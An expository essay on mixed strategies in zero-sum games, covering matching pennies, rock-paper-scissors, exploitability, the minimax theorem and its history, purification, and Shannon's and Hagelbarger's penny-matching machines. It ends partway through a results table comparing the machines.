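# Mixed strategies as a defence against opponent modelling in adversarial games

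## How a predictable player loses

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. Its best understood subject is the two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Two-handed poker is one example, and a penalty kick is very nearly another. The mathematician John von Neumann proved the central theorem about these games in 1928, and he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made them the core of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

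In many zero-sum games, a player whose choices the other side can predict will lose. The classical defence is to choose at random, with a set probability for each option. Tennis players, poker programs and AlphaStar, an AI system for the video game StarCraft, have all used some form of this defence. The reason for it is clearest in two children's games.

### Two games without a safe move

In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and both uncover their coins at the same moment. If the coins match, player 1 wins a point from player 2. If they differ, player 2 wins the point. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first:

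| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Rock-paper-scissors adds a third option and the possibility of a draw. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock:

| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: rock** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
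| **Player 1: paper** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1: scissors** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero. One number per cell is therefore enough, so u will stand for player 1's payoff.

A *pure strategy* is a complete plan of play that leaves nothing to chance, written as a member s of the set S of all such plans. J. D. Williams stresses in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer RAND published in 1954, that the plan must be complete but need not be good: a full list of poker strategies includes some that fold a royal flush. A plan in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors is a single move, so S has two members in the first game and three in the second.

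Being predictable does no harm in some zero-sum games. In one of Williams's examples, a couple chooses a camp site where two mountain roads cross. Ray picks one of four east-west roads and wants to camp high; Dotty picks one of four north-south roads and wants to camp low. One of Ray's roads has no crossing below 3,000 feet, and one of Dotty's has none above 3,000. Either of them can announce that road in advance without losing anything. Williams calls the place where these two roads cross a saddle-point, and estimates that a four-by-four table of random numbers has about a one in ten chance of containing one.

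Matching pennies has no saddle point. If player 1 knows which face player 2 will choose, player 1 wins the point, and any known move in rock-paper-scissors can be beaten in the same way. *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors* (Sakai, 2022) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's observation that no move in either game has any advantage in itself, and that all that matters is guessing correctly what the adversary will do.

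In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a boy of about eight wins all the marbles in his school at "even and odd", a version of matching pennies in which one child hides some marbles and the other guesses whether the number is even or odd. He wins by sizing up his opponents. He expects a simple child who has just won by hiding an even number to switch to odd, and a slightly cleverer one to think of switching, decide that this is too obvious, and stay with even.

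Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, had students at New York University play a version of the game. They paired the students for 24 rounds and called one player in each pair the misleader and the other the guesser. Theory predicts an even split, but across 55 pairs the guessers won about 53% of the rounds. When the game used neutral labels and the winner depended on which word the players' two letters spelled, the experimenters could no longer distinguish the guessers' edge from chance. But a small edge is compatible with very predictable play. Eliaz and Rubinstein calculate that if both players independently favour the same side 60% of the time, the guesser wins only 52% of rounds. A guesser who noticed the misleader's habit and always named the favoured side would win 60%.

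Poe's schoolboy wins because his classmates reason and he can follow their reasoning. Against a child who tossed a coin, he would be right half the time. Sakai treats the boy as an objection to the whole theory, arguing that in real play the cleverer player ends up with everything and the even split never arrives. But Sakai comes close to granting the point about the coin, noting the irony that a robot-like simpleton with no ambition to win might do better at rock-paper-scissors.

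### An opponent who only counts

Poe's boy needs insight into other children. A much cruder predictor can manage with a tally.

To say what the tally measures takes one more definition. A *mixed strategy*, or mixture, is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws. If y is player 2's mixture, it gives each pure strategy s a probability y(s), with

y(s) ≥ 0 for every s, and Σ y(s) = 1.

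Someone who always plays rock fits the definition too, with y(rock) = 1.

An *opponent model* is a player's estimate of how the other side will choose. To build the simplest one, player 1 counts how often player 2 has made each move and divides by the number of rounds:

ŷ(s) = n(s) / n,

where n(s) is the number of times move s has come up in n rounds. Player 1 then treats these frequencies as the probabilities for the next round and looks for the move that earns most against them. That move is the *best response*:

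BR(y) = the s that maximises u(s, y),

where u(s, y) is the average payoff of s against the mixture y. Player 1 has no reason to mix at this point, because an average over several moves cannot exceed the best of them. Game theorists call the whole routine of counting and best-responding fictitious play.

Suppose player 2 chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. After 50 rounds the tally might stand at 30, 10 and 10, which gives exactly those frequencies. Player 1 can now work out what each reply would earn, weighting every payoff by the chance of meeting it:

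| Player 1's reply | From meeting rock | From meeting paper | From meeting scissors | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | **+0.4** |
| Scissors | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

So player 1 answers with paper every time and wins 0.4 points per round on average, or about 40 points over the next hundred rounds. Player 1 comes out ahead even without knowing which rounds will bring rock, and despite losing one round in five to scissors. If player 2 had played each move a third of the time, every row of the table would have held one gain and one loss of the same size, and every reply would have averaged zero.

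Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, considers an opponent who favours paper, having played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. Scissors is the best response to these frequencies because it would win 60% of rounds and lose 25%, for an average gain of 0.35 per round.

*Exploitability* puts a number on this kind of weakness. It is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win, the value being the expected payoff that each side can secure whatever the other does. Both children's games have a value of zero. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes the definition as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. For player 2's mixture y that comes to

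ε(y) = max u(s, y) − v,

with v for the value to player 1 and the maximum taken over player 1's moves s. The 60-20-20 player has an exploitability of 0.4. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and the even mixture has none.

### What the counts miss

Early in a match the counts are noisy. After five rounds, the same player who favours rock might have shown two rocks, one paper and two scissors. The best response to that record is rock, which earns nothing on average against the player's true mixture.

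A player who acts on a model of an opponent can also be exploited. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on opponent modelling in games with hidden information, notes that a best response can become highly exploitable if the model behind it is wrong. A player who always plays paper against an opponent who favours rock is completely predictable, and loses a point a round once the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

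Counting moves also discards their order, and a longer record would not fix that. Ganzfried describes an opponent who repeats the cycle rock, paper, scissors. The frequencies settle at a third each, so every reply looks equally good, and a player who only counts will conclude that there is nothing to exploit. A player who noticed the cycle would win every round. A fixed order is one long pure strategy, even if the proportions are right, so for the defence to work player 2 has to draw each move independently of the earlier ones.

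Real players seem to have more trouble making the order of their moves random than playing each move equally often. Ganzfried ran two statistical tests on the records of 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. One tested whether a player used the three moves equally often. The other counted runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same move, to test whether the order looked independent. Only 27 people failed the test of proportions, while 178 failed the test of order (ten failed both). Ganzfried concludes that the remaining 305 were following the even mixture, but 50 rounds cannot establish this, because a player can pass both tests and still have some other habit.

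There is no obvious limit to how elaborate such a habit can be. According to *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015), a player in matching pennies can easily randomise, but recognising that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. A player with a subtle pattern may therefore break even for years against opponents who count moves, then lose heavily to a better predictor.

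### Past moves, probabilities and the draw

When people say that player 2 "has been read", they can mean that player 1 knows player 2's past moves, the probabilities player 2 uses, or the move player 2 has drawn for the coming round. These kinds of knowledge have very different consequences.

When a game repeats, players can usually see each other's past moves, and a long enough record of those moves also reveals the probabilities. *Mixed Strategies and Strictly vs. Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games*, a teaching note from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, illustrates this with a baseball pitcher. A batter who sees one curveball cannot tell whether the pitcher was mixing or had decided on a curveball. But if the pitcher mixes three to one over many pitches, anyone who counts them can find the ratio. A defence that relied on keeping the probabilities secret would therefore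 weaken as play continued.

According to Williams, a player who mixes strategies has to hide only the choice for each particular future play. The enemy may know all of the player's past actions and the mixture too, provided that the mixture is a good one. The surest way to hide the next choice is to delay making it. If player 2 rolls a die at the last moment to decide, neither a spy nor a good judge of character can discover the choice beforehand, because player 2 doesn't know it yet.

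*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) makes the same distinction for games in which one player commits first and the other replies after seeing the commitment. In rock-paper-scissors, committing to rock is clearly a bad idea, but committing to play each move a third of the time "does not hurt one bit". A player who rolls a die first and then commits to the result gains nothing from the die, because the opponent replies to the result rather than the odds. An opponent who sees the result wins a point every round, whether the player draws each move from an even mixture or always plays rock.

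An opponent who knows only that the odds are even wins nothing on average. A player using the even mixture can still lose ten rounds in a row, and Williams points out that expected values are a sensible guide only for a player who can withstand such swings.

Hiding the draw also does not help if the odds are bad. The player who chooses rock 60% of the time could take every move from a perfect random number generator, and an opponent who always played paper would still win an average of 0.4 per round. Equal odds are not always right either. In a variant of matching pennies that Sakai takes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, a match on heads is worth 2 points instead of 1. If player 2 keeps tossing a fair coin, player 1 can show heads every time, winning 2 points in half the rounds and losing 1 in the other half, for an average gain of half a point per round. Player 2 would lose less by showing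 heads less often.

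## The minimax theorem and why a known mixture is still safe

The lopsided version of matching pennies, in which a match on heads is worth 2 points instead of 1, is small enough to solve by hand. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |

Solving the game gives each player the optimal probabilities for choosing among their moves, and the expected payoff from using them against an opponent who knows those probabilities.

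### The best guarantee

Suppose first that neither player randomises. Player 1's worst outcome is a mismatch whichever face they pick, so they can guarantee no more than −1. Player 2 could lose 2 points by showing heads but only 1 by showing tails, so showing tails holds player 1 to at most 1 point. The gap between these two guarantees is 2 points. The UMBC teaching note calls such a gap "wriggle-room", because each player can gain by discovering the other's choice or by misleading the other about their own. A game with a saddle point, like the choice of camp site, has no gap.

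Now let player 1 show heads with probability p. The average payoff depends on what player 2 does:

against heads: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

against tails: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

Player 1 can count on only the smaller of these two numbers.

| Player 1's chance of heads | Against heads | Against tails | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| **0.4** | **0.2** | **0.2** | **0.2** |
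| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Showing heads more often helps player 1 against heads and hurts player 1 against tails, so the guarantee is highest where the payoffs in the two columns are equal. Setting 3p − 1 = 1 − 2p gives p = 2/5 and a guaranteed average of 1/5 of a point per round. Baez solves the same game in *Game Theory (Part 15)*, with the faces swapped and the stakes ten times as large. He draws the two payoffs as straight lines and follows whichever is lower, which produces a bent line that peaks where the two cross.

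Player 1 should show heads less often than tails, even though a match on heads pays double, because player 2 also knows the payoffs. If player 1 favoured heads, player 2 would show tails and collect on the mismatches.

If player 1 chooses by tossing a fair coin, the next move is as hard to guess as possible, but the guaranteed average payoff is only 0. Player 2 can hold player 1 to that average by always playing tails, even though a different mixture would guarantee player 1 a positive average payoff.

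Player 2 can use the same calculation to limit player 1's payoff. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 earns 3q − 1 by showing heads and 1 − 2q by showing tails. The larger of these is smallest at q = 2/5, where both equal 1/5. So player 1 can guarantee 1/5, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from averaging more. These bounds are equal, so 1/5 is the value of the game.

A single formula gives player 1's average payoff for any pair of mixtures:

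u(p, q) = 1/5 + 5(p − 2/5)(q − 2/5).

If p is exactly 2/5, the second term is zero, so the expected payoff does not depend on q. Player 2 may know p from a spy, from a tally of ten thousand rounds or from player 1's own announcement, but still loses 1/5 on average with either heads or tails. Even a perfectly accurate model of player 1's strategy therefore gives player 2 no advantage.

A safe mixture can still lose points. Player 2 can do no better than play the same odds, and with them player 2 loses about 20 points every hundred rounds.

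### The theorem and its proof

Von Neumann's theorem extends this result to every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has a finite list of pure strategies. Let A be the table of player 1's payoffs, with one row for each of player 1's pure strategies and one column for each of player 2's. Let p and q now stand for whole lists of probabilities, one for each row and one for each column. Player 1's expected payoff is p′Aq, which means that one multiplies each entry of the table by the chance of landing on it and adds up the results. (The prime turns the column of numbers p on its side so that the multiplication works.) Then

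max over p of min over q of p′Aq = min over q of max over p of p′Aq.

On the left side of the equation, player 1 chooses a mixture first, and player 2 then picks the reply that is worst for player 1. On the right side, player 2 chooses first. Going first with a known move loses the penny game, but when both players can mix, going first is no disadvantage. The number that both sides equal is the value of the game, v, and a strategy that guarantees its player the value is an *equilibrium strategy*. When both players use one, each is playing a best response to the other.

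If p\* is an equilibrium strategy for player 1, then p\*′Aq ≥ v for every q. This includes the q that player 2 would choose knowing the exact probabilities in p\*, so revealing the mixture cannot reduce player 1's expected payoff below v. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, a history of the result, likewise describes the worst case as the one in which the opponent has learned the player's strategy.

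The left side is never larger than the right, because player 1 cannot guarantee a payoff above the limit that player 2 can enforce. Proving that the two sides are equal is harder. Whitty, in *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, does this with linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities.

First add a constant to every payoff to make them all positive. This raises the value by the same constant and changes nobody's best choice. Adding 2 to the penny game gives a table with rows (4, 1) and (1, 3). Player 2 wants the smallest ceiling c that neither of player 1's moves can beat:

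4q₁ + q₂ ≤ c, q₁ + 3q₂ ≤ c, with q₁ + q₂ = 1.

Next divide everything by c and write x₁ = q₁/c and x₂ = q₂/c. The conditions become

4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 1,

and x₁ + x₂ now equals 1/c. To make the ceiling as low as possible, player 2 must make x₁ + x₂ as large as possible.

Player 1 wants the highest floor f that neither of player 2's moves can push the payoff below. The same division, with y₁ = p₁/f and y₂ = p₂/f, gives

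4y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1, y₁ + 3y₂ ≥ 1,

and player 1 has to make y₁ + y₂, which equals 1/f, as small as possible. (All the x's and y's must be zero or more, since they come from probabilities.)

Player 1's problem is player 2's with the rows and columns swapped, the inequalities reversed, and "largest" replaced by "smallest". Two linear programmes related in this way are each other's *duals*. According to the duality theorem, if each programme's conditions can be satisfied, the two have the same optimum. Here they always can be, because setting every x to zero satisfies the ceiling conditions and, since all the payoffs are positive, large enough y's satisfy the floor conditions. So 1/c = 1/f, and the floor equals the ceiling. The same argument works for a table with any number of rows and columns.

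In the penny game the solution is x₁ = 2/11 and x₂ = 3/11. Their sum is 5/11, so c = 11/5, and subtracting the 2 leaves 1/5. Multiplying x₁ and x₂ by 11/5 gives back player 2's odds of 2/5 and 3/5.

Both players use the same odds in this game because its table reads the same by rows as by columns. In Whitty's own example, which is less symmetrical, Alice and Bob each pick red or blue. With one choice of stakes, Alice wins 4 if they match, loses 6 if she picks red and Bob picks blue, and loses 2 if she picks blue and Bob picks red. This game is worth 1/4 of a point per round to Alice, although it looks fair because the average of her two losses equals her gain from a match. Alice secures this value by playing red 3/8 of the time, and Bob keeps her from averaging more by playing red 5/8 of the time.

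This proof relies heavily on the duality theorem, itself a substantial result. Other proofs exist, including one that uses rules for how a learner adjusts its play from round to round.

### From Borel's doubts to von Neumann and Morgenstern

The French mathematician Émile Borel worked on this problem several years before von Neumann, and for most of that time he believed the answer was no. Kjeldsen traces his views through a series of notes. In 1921 Borel studied symmetric games, in which neither player has a built-in advantage, and asked whether a player could mix strategies to get an even chance of winning whatever the other side did. He showed that this was possible with three pure strategies and was convinced that it would generally fail with more. By 1923 he had shown that it was also possible with five. He then thought seven would probably work too, but still expected failure for larger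 numbers. In 1926 he left the question open.

The historian Luca Dell'Aglio attributes these doubts to Borel's interest in psychology, since Borel often mentioned the advantage of being the better judge of one's opponent. Kjeldsen is not persuaded, because Borel was looking for a strategy that would protect a player no matter what the opponent did or knew, and skill in reading people is useless against such a strategy. Kjeldsen thinks Borel went wrong by looking at one player's mixture at a time, whereas von Neumann considered both players' choices together and so came to see the solution as a saddle point.

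Kjeldsen's reading seems better, because in 1924 Borel asked an arithmetical question, whether a player could avoid losing money on average against every possible mixture. The answer still mattered to psychology, because if Borel's doubts had been justified, some large symmetric games would have had no safe mixture, and a gifted reader of opponents like Poe's schoolboy could have beaten any player whose mixture he knew.

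Von Neumann presented his work in Göttingen in December 1926 and submitted the paper in July 1927. He learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the printer's proofs. *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* records that Borel, who had posed the problem, communicated von Neumann's first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. In the full 1928 paper, von Neumann has each player draw a numbered strategy from an urn with chosen probabilities. The proof covers a wider class of payoff functions than games require and does not use linear inequalities.

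Jean Ville linked the theorem to linear inequalities in 1938, when he published its first algebraic proof. Morgenstern came across the proof by chance in a library, and he and von Neumann then wrote a simpler one for their 1944 book. They use the geometry of convex sets to show that, for any payoff table, either player 2 has a mixture that holds player 1 to zero or less, or player 1 has a mixture that earns more than zero whatever player 2 does. So zero can never lie strictly inside a gap between the two players' guarantees. Subtracting any number from every payoff and repeating the argument shows that this number can't lie inside the gap either, so there is no gap.

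In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel had founded game theory and that von Neumann had merely "entered an open door", since earlier theorems on inequalities already implied the minimax theorem. Von Neumann replied that the connection had been far from obvious at the time, and that there could be no theory of games without the theorem.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also justified mixing on the grounds that a player who mixes properly is protected if the opponent finds out the strategy. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, call this the classical, "concealment" role of mixing. Many later theorists have found this rationale incomplete because of a peculiarity in the mathematics.

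### The problem of indifference

Suppose player 2 shows heads 2/5 of the time. Player 1 then averages 1/5 with either heads or tails. Any mixture of the two also averages 1/5, so player 1 could show heads every time and do just as well.

This is the *indifference condition*. At every equilibrium, all the pure strategies that a player mixes have the same expected payoff against the opponent's mixture. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) give the short proof in *Lecture 14*. If one of these strategies had a lower expected payoff than another, the player could do better by moving probability from the worse one to the better one, so the original mixture would not be a best response.

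Player 1 tosses a coin with odds of 2/5 because those odds make player 2 indifferent. If player 2 plays the equilibrium mixture, player 1 would get the same expected payoff with any other odds.

Part of the answer is that player 1 is indifferent only while player 2 sticks to 2/5. If player 1 always shows heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails, and player 1's average falls from 1/5 to −1. That is reason enough to mix in a repeated game against someone who keeps a tally. The objection is stronger if the game is played only once, or if player 1 feels sure that nobody is watching.

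Osborne and Rubinstein also doubt that the theory explains why people randomise when they do. They suggest that a child playing matching pennies with fingers is mostly trying to guess the other child's choice or mislead them. A tax authority does audit at random, but it wants taxpayers to know its policy and is far from indifferent about the probability of an audit.

Osborne and Rubinstein discuss another interpretation, in which nobody randomises. Players of the penny game would come from a large population in which 40% always show heads and 60% always show tails, so anyone who meets a random member faces the 2/5 mixture. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this account also has to explain what keeps these proportions stable. As a defence, it also requires that the opponent not recognise the individual, because player 2 can beat a known member of the heads group every time by showing tails.

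### Harsanyi's private payoffs

John Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, answered the objection by questioning whether the player is really indifferent. The numbers in a payoff table are only approximate, and on any given occasion a player may have some slight reason, hidden from the opponent, to prefer one move. The player is then almost never exactly indifferent and can choose the better move, but the choice still looks random to the opponent. Game theorists call this *purification*, because it replaces a mixed strategy with a pure one that depends on private information.

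For example, suppose each player in the penny game gets a private bonus for showing heads, drawn afresh each round and uniformly between −0.1 and +0.1 points. At equilibrium, each player shows heads if their bonus is above roughly 0.02 and tails otherwise. Player 1 then shows heads in 40.4% of rounds and player 2 in 39.6%. At those frequencies, heads is worth about 0.02 points less than tails to each player before the bonus, which explains the cut-off. Neither player randomises, because the bonus gives them a definite reason for every move. As the range of the bonuses shrinks, both frequencies approach 40%.

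Harsanyi proved that this works for almost all finite games. If the private variations are small and independent, every mixed-strategy equilibrium of the original game has a nearby equilibrium of the disturbed game in which players almost always have one best move. This answers both halves of the objection, because players have a reason for each move and the right frequencies arise without anyone aiming at them.

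Purification is weaker as an account of how to defend against prediction. The private bonus replaces a die roll, but unlike a die roll, it can leave clues to the player's choice. Osborne and Rubinstein make a related complaint about a version in which the private information has no effect on payoffs. If a manager's decisions depend on what the manager had for breakfast, they argue, a change in diet or in the price of eggs can alter the frequencies and upset everyone else's expectations. An opponent could also predict the manager's decisions by finding out what the manager ate. The better an opponent gets at detecting whatever drives a player's choices, the less random those choices look.

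The bonuses in the example also had to be independent, both between the players and from round to round. If both players' tastes depended on the weather, player 2 could use the weather to help predict player 1's next move. A player whose taste for heads lasted all evening would play heads every round. Harsanyi's theorem shows how sensible people could behave as the theory predicts without deliberately randomising, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular person's moods will be random enough to stop an opponent who studies them from predicting their moves.

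### A small chance of being found out

Reny and Robson restore the classical reason and use it to break the tie. Each player in their model has a private *type*, which is the probability that the player assigns to the opponent finding out the player's mixture.

Some arithmetic in the penny game shows why even a small probability matters. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a chance t that player 2 will learn p before moving and give the most damaging reply. Otherwise player 2 knows nothing and shows heads 2/5 of the time. Player 1's expected payoff is

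t × (the smaller of 3p − 1 and 1 − 2p) + (1 − t) × 1/5.

The second part is the same for every p, which is the indifference described earlier. The first part is largest at p = 2/5, so 2/5 is strictly better than every other choice whenever t is above zero. With a 1% chance of discovery, 2/5 yields 0.2 on average, while always showing heads yields 0.188. The same reasoning applies to any two-player zero-sum game in which the player has only one equilibrium strategy, because every other strategy does worse if the opponent discovers it and no better otherwise.

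Reny and Robson's theorem applies to two-player games, including those that are not zero-sum. They show that, apart from exceptional cases, one can approximate a mixed equilibrium by an equilibrium of the enlarged game in which almost every type has a strictly best choice. Different types may choose different mixtures. They therefore interpret a player's equilibrium mixture as partly deliberate randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which mixture the player has picked. Some deliberate randomising must remain when the best replies form a cycle, as they do in both of the children's games. In Harsanyi's account, by contrast, nobody needs to randomise.

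In this model, the opponent learns the probabilities of a player's moves but not which move will be drawn. An observer can learn those probabilities from a long record of play. In a game played only once, it is harder to see how an opponent could learn that a stranger plays heads with probability 0.4.

The incentive to randomise can also be very weak. With a 1% chance of discovery, a player who always shows heads gives up only 0.012 points per round. If this player also has a private bonus of 0.05 for heads, of the kind in Harsanyi's account, moving from 2/5 to always heads gains 0.03 in bonuses. This outweighs the loss, so the player has no reason to randomise. But if the chance of discovery is 10%, the loss rises to 0.12, and no bonus between −0.1 and +0.1 makes up for it. Harsanyi's explanation is therefore more convincing for casual play, where nobody is paying much attention. When the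 opponent is seriously trying to predict, the threat of discovery is large enough to justify deliberate randomising, as von Neumann and Morgenstern argued.

### Where the guarantee stops

The minimax theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games. Von Neumann set up his 1928 paper for any number of players, but Kjeldsen notes that he could not prove that optimal strategies exist in the general case. In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2 can hurt player 1 only by gaining the same amount. With three players, one opponent can hurt player 1 to the benefit of the other, or the two opponents can join forces, so an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player the equilibrium payoff.

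The players' interests must also be directly opposed. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a standard game in which two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 if they attend their favourite together, 1 if they attend the other concert together, and 0 if they go alone. In the mixed equilibrium, the Bach lover picks Bach with probability 2/3, the Stravinsky lover picks it with probability 1/3, and each averages 2/3. But if the Stravinsky lover always goes to Stravinsky, the Bach lover's mixture averages only 1/3. To guarantee an average of 2/3, the Bach lover would have to choose Bach just a third of the time. The Bach lover can also do better by revealing their choice than by concealing it, because if they announce "Bach" and the other believes them, the other will come along and the Bach lover will get 2.

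The guarantee is also limited to averages. In the penny game with both players at 2/5, player 1 loses 48% of the rounds. After ten rounds player 1 is behind about a quarter of the time, and after a hundred rounds still about 4% of the time.

A game may not be zero-sum if a player cares about more than the average result. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of two opponents who rank win, draw and loss in opposite orders, but both prefer a certain draw to an even chance of winning or losing. This shared preference means the game is not zero-sum. For the theorem to apply, the payoffs must reflect how the players value risks as well as results.

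Finally, an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit a weak opponent. In the penny game, showing heads with probability 2/5 earns player 1 an average of 0.2 points per round against someone who always shows heads, while always showing heads would earn 2. To earn more than 0.2, player 1 has to give up the guarantee. Poker programs face the same choice against every weak opponent.

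## Machines that predict people, monkeys and rats

An opponent gains nothing by studying a player who draws every move independently with the equilibrium probabilities. Most people who try to do this in their heads leave patterns. In the early 1950s, two researchers at Bell Laboratories built machines that looked for such patterns. Experimenters have since had students, monkeys and rats play against similar programs.

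### Habits in made-up random sequences

In 1937 the Zenith Radio Company sponsored a radio series in which a panel in Chicago tried to send random sequences of symbols to the audience by telepathy. A roulette wheel picked the symbols, and listeners mailed in their guesses, which were right suspiciously often. Poundstone reports in *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* that the psychologist Louis Goodfellow found the guesses were not random. Listeners sent in much the same patterns after every broadcast, so they scored well when the wheel happened to produce a popular one, as it did for ten of the fifteen sequences.

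Goodfellow also asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to invent five coin tosses, and 78% started with heads. Given five symbols to choose from, 35% started with the circle, where an even spread would give 20%. Listeners' later guesses were predictable too, because they split their five guesses as evenly as they could and avoided long streaks. Their most common sequence was HHTHT, where H is the favourite opening symbol. It was almost thirty times as common as TTTTT, though a fair coin produces the two equally often. HTHTH was the least popular sequence with a three-two split, apparently because perfect alternation looked too neat.

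Players also react to the result of each round. They commonly repeat a move that has just won and change one that has just lost, a habit known as win-stay, lose-shift. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) cites an experiment by Wang, Xu and Zhou in which people playing rock-paper-scissors did roughly this. A count of how often a player makes each move can miss this habit, so a predictor has to record what the player does after each kind of result.

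### Shannon's machine

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a machine that did so. His 1953 memo, which Boing Boing quotes at length, describes a version of matching pennies in which the machine tries to match the player's choice. Before each round, the machine takes account of three facts:

- whether the player won or lost the round before last;
- whether the player then made the same choice again or a different one;
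- whether the player won or lost the last round.

Each fact has two possible values, which makes eight situations. For each situation, the machine stores what the player did next the last two times it came up, as "same" or "different". If the two records agree, the machine predicts that the player will do the same thing again and moves to match. If they disagree, or the situation has not yet come up twice, the machine chooses at random. Two records for each of the eight situations take up only 16 bits of memory, but according to the South China Morning Post the machine "beat all comers".

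Suppose the player follows win-stay, lose-shift without exception. A match might begin like this:

| Round | Situation, from the player's side | Machine's records for it | Machine | Player | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | none | heads (random) | heads | machine |
| 2 | none yet | none | tails (random) | tails | machine |
| 3 | lost, different, lost | none | heads (random) | heads | machine |
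| 4 | lost, different, lost | different | heads (random) | tails | player |
| 5 | lost, different, won | none | tails (random) | tails | machine |
| 6 | won, same, lost | none | heads (random) | heads | machine |
| 7 | lost, different, lost | different, different | tails (predicted) | tails | machine |
| 8 | lost, different, lost | different, different | heads (predicted) | heads | machine |

The machine wins five of the first six rounds by luck, since it is only guessing. From round 7 on, the player changes after each loss, the machine predicts the change, and the new loss puts the player back in the same situation, so the player loses every round for as long as the habit lasts. A single departure from the habit would win the player a round and leave the machine with two conflicting records for that situation, so it would go back to guessing there.

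An opponent who knew how the machine worked could win three-quarters of the rounds on average. Whenever the two records agree, the opponent knows the machine's next move and can win by doing the opposite. The records then disagree, so the machine plays at random the next time that situation arises. If the opponent repeats their latest response in that round, the records agree again and the machine's next move in that situation is predictable. The opponent therefore alternates between a certain win and a round with an even chance of winning.

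### SEER and its retreat to chance

Shannon's machine was a simplified version of one that his colleague David Hagelbarger had built and described in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956). Hagelbarger thought that a computer able to adjust to a changing environment would be useful to the telephone industry, which had a huge number of customers with changing needs, and a penny-matching machine was a step towards such a computer.

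*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) sets out SEER's rules. SEER uses the same eight situations, but defined from its own side: whether it won or lost, whether it then played the same or differently, and whether that choice won or lost. For each situation, it stores a counter and a record of whether it won both, one or neither of its last two rounds in that situation. The counter goes up by one when "same" would have been the winning choice and down by one when "different" would have been. It stops at +3 and −3, so old rounds cannot outweigh recent ones for long.

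The counter supplies an instruction, and SEER's last two results in the situation determine how likely it is to follow that instruction. After two wins, SEER always follows it. After one win and one loss, SEER follows it with probability 3/4. After two losses, SEER disregards the counter and plays "same" or "different" with equal probability.

Suppose the counter for a situation stands at +3 and SEER has won twice. It plays "same". If the opponent has anticipated this, SEER loses and the counter drops to +2. The next time the situation comes up, SEER probably plays "same" again. If it loses again, the counter drops to +1, which still favours "same", but SEER now tosses a coin. If it wins with the toss, it goes back to following the counter three times out of four.

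The coin toss is the mixed-strategy defence, and SEER uses it only when its opponent seems to be predicting its moves. Two losses in a row are weak evidence of this, since they also happen a quarter of the time by chance, but playing at random for a while does little harm if the opponent isn't predicting SEER after all. An opponent who could see the whole of SEER's memory would win every round if the machine always followed its counter. SEER's rules limit such an opponent to winning two-thirds of the rounds in the long run, compared with three-quarters against Shannon's machine.

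### The match between the machines

Hagelbarger reported that colleagues built an umpire machine to connect SEER to Shannon's machine and let the two play several thousand games. Neither player was built to read the other's memory. Shannon's simpler machine, which used about half as many relays, won by about 55 to 45, and Hagelbarger credited its "agility". It drops a pattern after one failure, whereas SEER's counter can keep indicating a choice that has failed several times.

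Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software and had them play ten games of 200 rounds. SEER was ahead after 50 rounds in three of the ten games, while both memories were still nearly empty, but it was behind in all ten after 100 rounds and stayed behind. They then added a program of their own, which searches the whole game for earlier stretches that resemble the latest few rounds and predicts that the opponent will do what followed the longest useful match. Their averages were:

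| Pairing | After 100 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's machine against SEER | 55.8 to 44.2 | 112.8 to 87.2 |
| Longer-memory program against SEER | 54.6 to 45.4 | 112.6 to 87.4 |
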